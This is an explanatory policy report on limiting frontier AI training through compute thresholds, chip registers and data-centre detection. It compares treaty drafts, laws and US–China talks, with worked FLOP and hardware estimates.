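These are upper limits, since a laptop's memory also has to hold its operating system. Developers design models for such machines. OpenAI released two open-weight models in 2025, building the smaller, gpt-oss-20b, to run in 16 gigabytes of memory and the larger, gpt-oss-120b, to run on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Models of this size are generally less capable than trillion-weight models from the same period, so whether a government needs to worry about laptops depends on which capability it is concerned about.

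Llama 3.1 405B took far more hardware to train than it takes to run. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train it, which would take 16 H100s about 150 years. At 8 bits per weight, the model takes up 405 gigabytes, and a single server with eight H100s can run it. At 4 bits, it takes up just over 200 gigabytes, which is too much for the laptops in the table but not for a large workstation.

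A user who can tolerate slow answers may not need an AI chip. Many recent large models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only some of their weights for each token. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion per token. An ordinary server with more than a terabyte of conventional memory can hold the whole model at 8 bits per weight. The server has to read 32 gigabytes for each token, and a current server processor can read roughly 400 gigabytes per second, so it could produce at most about 12 tokens, or nine words, per second. That limit is faster than most people read, though actual speeds would be lower. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis leaves out ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards, as do most plans for tracking AI chips. A rule that relied on such tracking to control who runs a model would miss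 these machines.

### Companies, sites and machines

Few companies have trained very large models. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, from 12 developers including Google, OpenAI, Huawei and the French company Mistral. It could not rule out another 22 models. Fewer models had passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the first that Epoch AI placed above that level, xAI's Grok-3, appeared only in February 2025. Extrapolating from current trends, Epoch AI expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. One company may account for several of these models.

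A developer also needs much more computing power than its largest training run uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs. The five leading developers each used between 615,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, several times what the 145-day run requires.

More companies could train a frontier model than do, because much of the hardware belongs to companies other than the leading developers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world total. A training limit would therefore have to cover cloud companies and their other large customers as well as the leading developers. That would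 still be dozens of organisations, perhaps a few hundred, all of them large businesses or governments.

Pilz and Heim's counts of sites are more than three years old and are given as 70% confidence intervals, so the true numbers could easily lie outside them. Later counts define a data centre differently. Digitalisation World's *Hyperscale data centre count hits 1,136* reports that the number of large sites run by the biggest cloud and internet companies doubled in the five years to the end of 2024. For smaller sites, EnergyNow (2025) repeats the data company Statista's figure of 4,165 data centres in the United States, nearly 38% of the world total. This implies about 11,000 worldwide, near the bottom of Pilz and Heim's range for sites above 0.1 megawatts, but EnergyNow does not give the minimum size for inclusion.

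A count of AI sites is more useful for a training limit. By late November 2026, Epoch AI had catalogued 99 AI data centres with 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment, an average of about 160 megawatts each. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had computing power equal to 1.475 million H100s. If all of it could work on one run with 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, it would finish 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in five days. Epoch AI estimates that its catalogue covers 46% of the world's AI computing power, though the share could be from 30% to 79%. The missing sites are probably smaller on average, because large ones are easier to notice. A limit around 10<sup>26</sup> or 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP may therefore have to cover a few hundred sites.

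Sites much smaller than Colossus 2 still matter. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2's computing power. That is about 100,000 H100-equivalents (7% of 1.475 million), enough for the five-month run in the first example. According to Epoch AI's records, no known site was that large in August 2024.

The number of machines that can run a capable model is much harder to estimate. One starting point is the number of AI chips held by smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data on 20.2 million AI chips, probably measured in H100-equivalents. Of these, 15.7 million belong to identified companies, 1.12 million to owners in China, and the remaining 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. In groups of 16, those 3.36 million chips would make 210,000 clusters, each able to run a one-terabyte model. The actual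 number of owners must be far lower, because many of them hold hundreds or thousands of chips, but the existing hardware could supply that many small clusters if its owners resold it.

Governments can influence this number. Barnett suggests selling fewer AI chips directly to small buyers and steering those buyers to cloud services, so that the hardware stays in a small number of large data centres. This would not affect graphics cards and laptops. The world has hundreds of millions of computers with at least 16 gigabytes of memory, bought for purposes other than running AI. If a dangerous model could fit on one of these, a hardware-based access control would have to cover a large part of the population.

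### Large services need large fleets

Running a model is hard to detect only on a small scale. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, Epoch AI reports, and about half of its computing in 2025 went to serving users. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A government can find services of this size as easily as it finds training runs, often in the same buildings.

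A service with a million users can still be small in hardware terms. At OpenAI's average of 1,150 users per H100-equivalent, it would need about 870 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate roughly one kilowatt for each, so the service would draw less than one megawatt, as many ordinary commercial buildings do. Its hardware would be hard to spot, but a regulator could find the service without looking for chips, because a service that size has to advertise, take payments and answer complaints.

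Automated research has no customers to give it away. Suppose a developer runs 30,000 copies of a model that uses 32 billion weights at a time, as Kimi K2 does, and each copy produces 50 tokens per second. At two FLOP per weight, the hardware must deliver:

- Operations per second: 30,000 × 50 × 2 × 3.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> = 9.6 × 10<sup>16</sup>.
- H100s at 10% utilisation: 9.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> ÷ 10<sup>14</sup> = 960.

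The utilisation is lower than in training because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. This estimate leaves out reading documents and code, and a frontier model may use several times as many weights per token. Even so, tens of thousands of artificial researchers might need only a few megawatts. That makes Barnett's suggestion that dangerous amounts of inference might be possible only on large clusters less reassuring. However, the researchers would also need chips to test their ideas, and in 2024 OpenAI used more computing power for experiments than for final training runs.

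## Drafting a limit on training

A government that decides to limit training must define a training run, choose the size at which the rule begins, and decide what happens above that size. It must also decide how to treat further training of existing models and when the limit ends. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Barnett builds on this draft. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, sets out a version of the agreement article by article.

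### What to measure

Most drafts measure the total FLOP of a training run. A developer that trains with 8-bit operations could report a lower total by converting them to 16-bit operations. A chip can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second, so each would count as about half a 16-bit operation. *Article II* of If Anyone Builds It's treaty prevents this by requiring the developer to count either the operations it actually performed or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A run of 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> 8-bit operations would break a 10<sup>24</sup> limit, even though it is equivalent to about 0.75 × 10<sup>24</sup> 16-bit operations.

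The drafter must also decide which computations belong to the run. Article II covers any process that optimises a model's weights, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play, in which a model learns by competing against itself. It does not cover techniques that leave the weights unchanged, such as better prompts and inference scaling. The definition also does not mention the computation used when an existing model writes training text for a new one. The European Union's AI Act is broader here, because its recitals count the generation of such synthetic data towards the training total.

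The FLOP total is only indirect evidence of danger, however carefully a drafter defines it. Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so thresholds are likely to miss the models that matter. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini is an example of such a model. A threshold may also cover harmless models, such as one trained on weather data in a very large run.

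Heim and Koessler replied to this kind of objection in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but consider it the best available measure for a first screening. It correlates with capability, is quantifiable, and can be checked by outsiders. Developers can also calculate it before training starts, when there is no model yet to test for dangerous capabilities. Heim and Koessler would use the threshold to decide which developers must notify the government and have their models evaluated. The evaluation results, not the FLOP total, would then determine which precautions are appropriate.

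This is a good defence of a rule that requires declaration, because a later evaluation can clear a harmless model. It gives much less support to a ban, because a forbidden run produces no model to evaluate and the FLOP total alone decides the outcome. Scher and colleagues instead justify their ban by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and that setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. Anyone who doubts that a catastrophe is likely will find this argument weak, however good FLOP is as a proxy.

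### Where to set the threshold

The limits in proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand. Besides the MIRI draft and the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, two proposals give specific figures. One is *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti (founder of the campaign group ControlAI) and colleagues. The other is *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. The table compares these proposals with laws in the European Union, California and New York.

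| Proposal or law | Bans training runs above | Other duties begin at | What those duties are |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (10<sup>23</sup> for post-training) | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP; clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Approval and monitoring of runs; registration and monitoring of clusters |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> | – | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | Licence |
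| Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | Licence |
| EU AI Act | No ban | 10<sup>25</sup> | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | No ban | 10<sup>26</sup> | Published safety framework, incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No ban | 10<sup>26</sup> | Much the same as California's |

A ban at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would have allowed almost every model to date. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and only the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, may have reached the limit. Under such a ban, developers could keep training at the scale of 2025 while improving their methods. A ban at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would rule out new models on the scale of GPT-4, a model from 2023.

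The MIRI threshold is lower still. Scher and colleagues note that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Nobody could train either model again under the treaty. Even GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and would have needed approval. The threshold is deliberately low because training methods are likely to improve before a treaty takes effect, so a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP will by then produce a better model than it does today, perhaps a much better one. The treaty therefore lets its technical staff change the thresholds.

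A lower limit needs better enforcement, because breaking it takes fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the enforcement measures in each proposal and found that the MIRI draft and *A Narrow Path* include ways to look for hidden data centres, such as satellite images and power-use monitoring. The proposals by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues include none. The omission matters more for Al Ramiah and colleagues, because someone with only 800 H100s could break their ban within a year, whereas breaking Aguirre's in that time would take about 80,000.

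### Ban, license or declare

The three laws leave developers free to train models of any size. In the European Union, a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider may argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold does. This approach is close to the screening that Heim and Koessler recommend.

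California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's law is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Under either law, a developer that meets these duties can start a training run of any size.

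Licensing lies between declaration and a ban, because the regulator can refuse. The MIRI draft combines a ban at the top with a form of licensing below it. Under If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, a government must report any planned run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to a new international agency before the run begins, whether the government or a company will carry it out. The procedure has several steps:

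1. The report includes all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. Agency staff also get supervised access to the training data, and can refuse the run if that access is inadequate.
2. The agency approves in advance a set of small changes that the developer may make during training.
3. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the developer may begin. The agency can extend this period as often as it likes, but the government can appeal against excessive delay.
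4. During the run, the agency can monitor progress and demand copies of the model, including the final version.
5. If the model shows worrying capabilities or behaviour, the agency can pause that run or a whole class of runs.

Scher and colleagues add that inspectors would check that these medium-sized runs use only approved methods, perhaps from a published list. A new algorithm would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. The agreement restricts research because a cap on FLOP alone would let developers make better models by improving their algorithms.

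The 30-day rule appears to favour the applicant, but unlimited extensions would let a cautious agency delay a run for months without refusing it. The agency would also hold the code and models of every serious developer, including those of rival states. Article IV requires "robust security practices" and forbids the agency from sharing what it learns unless it finds a violation. Scher and colleagues still list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

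### Further training of existing models

If a limit covered only new models, a developer could get around it by downloading a strong open-weight model and training it further. To address this, the MIRI draft limits post-training to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the general limit, and counts any training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training.

This still leaves a lot of room for ordinary fine-tuning. With the rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight for each token, someone adapting Kimi K2, which uses 32 billion weights at a time, could do the following:

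- Without a report: 10<sup>22</sup> ÷ (6 × 3.2 × 10<sup>10</sup>) = about 52 billion tokens.
- Up to the ban: 10<sup>23</sup> ÷ (6 × 3.2 × 10<sup>10</sup>) = about 520 billion tokens.

A hospital or law firm training a model on its own documents would be unlikely to reach even the lower figure. Reinforcement learning would use up the allowance faster because the model has to make many attempts at each task.

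Articles II and IV do not add up successive runs on the same model. A developer could therefore divide a large post-training run into many small ones, each below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and report none of them. California's law shows one way to prevent this. Its compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer.

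Counting all the computation that went into a model creates a problem for people who modify someone else's. If they inherited the original model's whole total, a small firm that fine-tuned a frontier model for a day would have the duties of a frontier developer. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 avoid this by giving someone who modifies a model a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a third is about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The MIRI ban would begin at less than a hundredth of that amount. A treaty against superintelligence has to account for modifications that use little computation but make a model much more dangerous. The European rule can ignore them because it is meant to decide who is responsible for a product.

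### Chips, and what stays free

The MIRI draft also regulates hardware, because inspectors cannot check a limit on training runs without knowing where the chips are. It covers any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. *If Anyone Builds It* counts chips as one group if they are in the same place, are in machines connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or are networked to work on the same task. Someone with two servers of eight H100s each who added a third in the same building would bring all three under the rule.

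Other chips count according to their *total processing performance*, which is speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used. An H100 does 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 990 × 16 = 15,840. With 8-bit numbers the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the score is nearly the same and a chip's owner gains almost nothing by quoting a different format.

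Groups above the limit may operate only in monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. The inspectors would mainly determine whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if inspectors cannot be sure, the draft requires the owner to switch the chips off and let inspectors verify that they stay off.

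Governments, companies and individuals could still do a good deal without asking anyone:

- They could train models with less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.
- They could run existing models, with inspection only for clusters above the limit.

The agency could also permit larger runs for purposes such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety tests. Each exemption would require a two-thirds majority of the treaty's executive council. Scher and colleagues propose that the council initially consist of only the United States and China, in which case both would have to agree.

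The limits on chips and on training do not quite match, because an unmonitored cluster could carry out a forbidden post-training run in a few months. The agency would have to rely on informants or intelligence services to find out. At 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the point at which a government must report a run, in about two weeks. They would reach 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, where the ban on post-training begins, in 145 days, or half that with 8-bit numbers. The limit on chips guards better against forbidden pre-training, which begins at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and would take the same chips about four years at 16 bits.

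### Limiting the share of computing spent on research

A government can also limit how much of a developer's computing power goes to making better models, without limiting individual runs. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project set out four options for the United States, which it called tentative.

The simplest limit is a temporary pause. Companies would have to spend all their computing power on inference for outside customers, leaving none for research or training. They would keep their revenue, and their customers would keep access to existing models. The AI Futures Project sees two weaknesses. Companies might stockpile training data to use when the pause ends, and human staff would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

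A longer-lasting version sets minimum shares of computing power for two uses, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% that could go to improving capabilities. Safety research is hard to distinguish from other research, so companies would have to publish nearly all of its code and results. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. Too much openness could make the safety research less useful, because companies would keep their best methods out of it. The project therefore suggests starting with a safety share of about 5%.

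Companies would also have to promise not to train on customer data or buy text written by AI. Otherwise a friendly customer could use the "external" share to produce training data and send it back.

A share limit does not prevent large runs, as a calculation with OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 shows:

- Computing power left for capabilities: 5% of 1.74 million = 87,000 H100-equivalents.
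- Speed achieved at 40% utilisation: 87,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second.
- Time for a run the size of Grok 4's: 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup>) = 1.4 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about five and a half months.

The company would have nothing left for experiments in the meantime, and this would cause most of the slowdown. But the permitted amount grows with every data centre the company builds, so the AI Futures Project wants the government to measure the models' capabilities and adjust the shares. It also concedes that most of the extra time gained from a constant share comes while models are still relatively weak, when the time is least valuable.

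Its third option restricts which models companies may use for their own research, for example to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then usually have access to a model before the company used it to build its successor. If progress were slow, the rule would hold companies back very little, so people who doubt that automated research will be explosive might accept it. Auditors would have to decide whether a given task counts as AI research.

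The fourth option limits risk itself. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to stay below a maximum. The project's illustrative figure is about 1% per month for each of three companies. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. This option comes closest to measuring the danger, so it best answers the objection to using FLOP as a proxy. But it depends on estimates nobody can check against experience. Companies would press assessors for lower estimates, and a government could use higher ones against a company it disliked.

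*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 2026) proposed a preliminary step for the same project. Companies would regularly report how they divide their computing power among AI research, safety research and outside customers. Auditors would check that the hardware they can see is doing what the company claims, and that the company has no other hardware.

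Lifland argues that nearly every other rule, including approval for training runs, depends on these checks, because a company could otherwise do a forbidden run on machines the auditors can't see. He also criticises rules that only delay training, because researchers would keep improving their methods in the meantime. Those improvements could cause a sudden jump in capability once the government allowed the next run, or a foreign state could steal them. A cap on research computing would slow this work too. The MIRI draft addresses the same problem by restricting the research itself, which is far more intrusive.

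Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the companies in a voluntary accord with the White House, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have promised to appoint outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The auditors are to monitor the safety of models, but the companies have not promised to disclose how they divide their computing power.

### When the limit ends

Countries may be reluctant to sign a training limit that has no exit, but a limit with an easy exit may not last. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) distinguishes a *relaxation condition*, which raises the permitted amount of computation, perhaps in several steps, from a *termination condition*, which ends the agreement permanently.

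Finke examined eight treaties on weapons and the environment, and none of them ends when the parties have achieved a defined goal. Most of their exit clauses are for a state that wants to leave early. The 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear arms, for example, lasted 15 years and let either side withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea used one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other members still do not recognise its withdrawal.

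Finke judges possible conditions for an AI agreement by how accurately they track the danger, how easily the parties can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve, and whether they have worked before. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it tracks the danger poorly. Developers could also prepare to restart at full speed when it expires. Progress in safety research would be the most accurate condition, but experts do not agree on what would be enough. An absence of accidents is weak evidence that the danger has passed, because any accidents would come from the models allowed under the limit, not the more powerful ones it prevents. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also deliberately cause an accident.

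Scher and colleagues would keep their limit until the world had met demanding conditions, which could take decades. These may include a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored project to develop AI. Finke points out that if the project had to include a particular country, that country could keep the limit in force by refusing to join.

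Finke recommends an agreement that ends after five years. In that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw with four months' notice. Finke based the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members would have time to respond if an outsider began to build one.

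The weakness of this plan is that a state could resume training just by rejecting every proposed condition and refusing the extension. By then, five years of chip production would have given it far more computing power than it had at the start. The AI Futures Project warns that this much computing power could lead to very rapid progress once an agreement collapses. A drafter worried about this could make the existing limit continue until the parties agree to change it, but Finke's analysis suggests that fewer states would then sign.

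### Where talks between the United States and China stand

How long a limit can last depends on whom it binds. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The AI Futures Project expects it to take about a year, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and methods, which would stop improving. Both groups therefore want an agreement between the two countries.

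As of December 2026, nothing the US and Chinese governments have announced limits training. They began talks on AI in 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that at a 2024 meeting in Switzerland, Chinese officials treated American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls on chips. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally regards American proposals for limits as a trap. Later in 2024, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

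President Trump's administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls it an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

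Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the US-China agenda on AI in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command of the technology. Such testing fits a rule that requires declaration much better than it fits a ban.

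Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, which China opposed, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The presidents were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

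Specialists expect modest results. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited agreement may be close to the most the relationship allows. China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, which gives it a reason to keep training.

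Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in December, hopes to bring more countries in. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants G20 leaders to adopt a pact on common AI safety standards at their summit in Manchester in November 2027. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises reporting by Politico, says that the pact would need approval from both Washington and Beijing, and that few people know what form it would take.

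## Finding the chips

Inspectors can enforce a limit on training only for chips they know about. They can track a chip from the factory or find it after it has been sold. Barnett considers tracking much easier, because a few plants make all the new AI chips, while millions of chips already sold are scattered around the world. An agreement would still need both methods, because a register of new chips leaves out those that existed before it began. These may include *hidden capacity*, meaning chips that could be used to break the rule and whose existence or location the inspectors do not know. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if inspectors could never lose track of a new chip, they would have to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement starts.

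### Following new chips from the factory

Chipmaking depends on lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon disc called a wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML makes machines that use it. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, one of these machines weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors.

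An AI processor also needs memory that supplies data very quickly. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make this *high-bandwidth memory* by stacking memory chips. A plant then mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC dominates this step too, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative of comparable scale or quality.

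They propose to track every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored data centre. A register of that kind could hold the following entries:

| Stage | Who does it | What the register could record |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Each machine's serial number, buyer and location |
| Fabrication | TSMC, for almost all advanced processors | Wafers started, the design on each, working processors per wafer |
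| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Stacks shipped and the plant that received them |
| Packaging and testing | Mainly TSMC | An identity number for each finished chip, and the number scrapped |
| Server assembly | Companies such as Super Micro | Which chips are in which server, and who bought it |
| Installation | The data centre's owner | Address, date of arrival, later moves, failures and disposal |

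Inspectors could check neighbouring entries against each other. An H100, for example, uses five stacks of memory. If a packaging plant received five million stacks and reported 900,000 finished H100s, it would have to account for the other 500,000 stacks, enough for 100,000 chips.

Governments would also prohibit, by default, any transfer of chips or chipmaking equipment outside the monitored system, and would halt production at any plant that inspectors could not track. As a last resort, they could halt all AI chip production, which is feasible because so few plants make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today because such factories are too large and complex. If weaker chips became sufficient for a violation, a secret factory would be more practical, but it would still be bigger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

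The register's weak point is that it depends on governments cooperating. Chinese factories already make some AI chips for Huawei without extreme ultraviolet machines, and those chips would enter the register only if the Chinese government agreed. Koopmanschap and Barten assess technical feasibility but not questions of sovereignty, including how the United States and China would check each other's registers.

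A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 already requires companies that fabricate or package certain advanced chips to get a licence before transferring them if the designer is not on an approved or authorised list, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). These companies therefore have to know whose design they are making, but the rule does not require them to track the chips afterwards.

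After installation, someone has to check that the chip stays at its registered location. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe two methods. Inspectors can visit, count the chips and install security cameras, which they could start doing immediately if owners let them in. Alternatively, servers in known places can check the chip's location by sending it messages and timing the replies. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away, which is precise enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen. Delaying the reply can make a chip appear further away than it is, but not nearer.

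The chip identifies itself with a secret key, so someone who extracts the key can make another device answer from the approved address while the real chip is elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think current chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on this method. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let the Commerce Department use a version of this method to verify where exported chips are. The bill was on its way to a vote of the full House of Representatives in March 2026, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*.

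### Tracing chips that someone already owns

The search for chips already sold begins with paperwork. Analysts can name the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote in July 2026, the large sites that Epoch AI had catalogued from satellite images, permits and other public sources housed only 15% of the chips. By late November, the catalogue had grown to cover an estimated 46%.

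A government could simply order the known owners to declare their sites. That would leave 4.5 million chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat this figure as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is too high to be reassuring, as the formula for training time shows:

- Speed achieved by a million H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation: 10<sup>6</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second.
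- Time for a run the size of Grok 4's: 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>20</sup>) = 1.25 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or about two weeks.

The missing chips are very unlikely to all be in one place, but a tenth of them could finish the same run in five months.

Other records can narrow the search. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using documents from companies that supply data centres, because a site needs many specialised components besides chips. It also suggests comparing buildings with their design plans to check for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. Staff may report a secret site, especially if an agreement protects whistleblowers. These sources are less useful for small sites, which buy less equipment and employ fewer people. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the makers of the public catalogue acknowledge that they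 will miss some obscure sites, and that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could together have significant computing power.

### What gives a data centre away

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a large AI site needs cooling equipment, which is usually outdoors. In *CoreWeave Chester VA*, for example, Epoch AI judged from satellite images that one building was operating because its cooling-tower fans showed coloured streaks. Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving object leaves a coloured trace. Epoch AI estimated that the site had 82 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to 88,000 H100s.

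Koopmanschap and Barten examined how such clues change as a site gets smaller, assuming each H100-equivalent uses about one kilowatt. The table adds the largest training run that each site could finish in a year at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Largest run in a year | Cooling visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Rows of cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant |
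| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Air-cooled units like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Ordinary air-conditioning units |

The 10-megawatt site is conspicuous because it has a lot of cooling for its size. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres, and cooling towers usually serve much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore a good reason to look more closely.

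A one-megawatt data centre is too small for cooling towers to be economic, so it uses air-cooled chillers. These are long metal boxes on the roof or the ground, and they are also common on hotels and mid-sized offices. A 100-kilowatt data centre fits in a 12-metre shipping container. It needs two to six cooling units with condensers outside, similar to the packaged air-conditioning in 43% of American commercial buildings. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites and can photograph a building from the side, but they still capture only its exterior. They must also either get permission to enter the country's airspace or fly there secretly.

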